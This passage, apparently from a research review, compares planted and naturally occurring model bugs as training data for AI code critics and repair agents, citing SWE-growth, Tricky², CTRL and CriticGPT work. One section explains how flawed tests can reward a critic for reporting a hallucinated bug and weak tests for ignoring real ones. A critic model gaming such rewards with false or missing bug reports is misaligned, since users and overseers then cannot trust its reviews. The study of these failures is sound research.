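The researchers also reused failed repairs as new bugs. When a model misdiagnoses a planted bug and repairs it wrongly, it makes a natural mistake, so the resulting program contains both kinds of bug. The full method raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 points, but that gain can't be credited to the failed repairs alone.

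*SWE-growth* (2026) instead trains the bug-planting model to make bugs useful for teaching. In one example, a stronger teacher model repaired the bug in all four attempts and the student repaired it in two, so the student had successful repairs to learn from. Both methods train repair agents, and it is unknown whether their bugs would also make good practice for a critic.

Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) wanted programs that contain both human and model mistakes, so for *Tricky²* they had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add one bug at a time to competition programs. They accept that natural model mistakes would be more realistic, but call collecting them at scale "infeasible" because records rarely show which code a model wrote and much code is private.

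That is a good reason if the bugs must come from software in everyday use, but it is less convincing for competition problems, where CTRL collected natural mistakes simply by having a model write the programs. Granger and colleagues also needed programs that contained both a model mistake and a human mistake, with a record of who made each, and such programs are rare.

### Choosing between tests and planting

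Where good tests exist, natural mistakes are cheaper to collect than inserted bugs because they need no contractors. Researchers can also collect a new set whenever the generator changes, and the set will include errors that nobody would think to insert. The main drawback is that better generators make fewer mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues expect this to limit their method as models stop breaking tests, and suggest having the weaker student model make the bugs.

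Flawed tests can also reward a critic for bad criticism. In one problem from OpenAI's audit, the user asks for a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests require a new function called "get_annotation" that the request doesn't mention. A critic trained with CTRL's reward on such a problem would earn the most by demanding that name, although a user would rightly see the demand as a hallucinated bug. Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Weak tests cause the opposite error by rewarding a critic for leaving real bugs alone.

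This could easily happen with the "/safedir" program. If no test used a similarly named directory, the program would pass and the critic would learn nothing about the security hole. A contractor could insert the same bug and describe it without writing a test.

The case for planting errors is strongest in the open-ended tasks that McAleese and colleagues had in mind. A person can put a false statement into an essay or a flawed step into an argument, but no test suite will find the errors a model makes by itself. So CTRL doesn't replace planted errors in these tasks, however well it works on competition problems.

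For code that does have tests, the two methods could be combined. Contractors could write descriptions of natural bugs with the help of an input that makes each program fail, since having such an input makes a bug much easier to diagnose. This would supply the described natural bugs that the CriticGPT experiments lacked.
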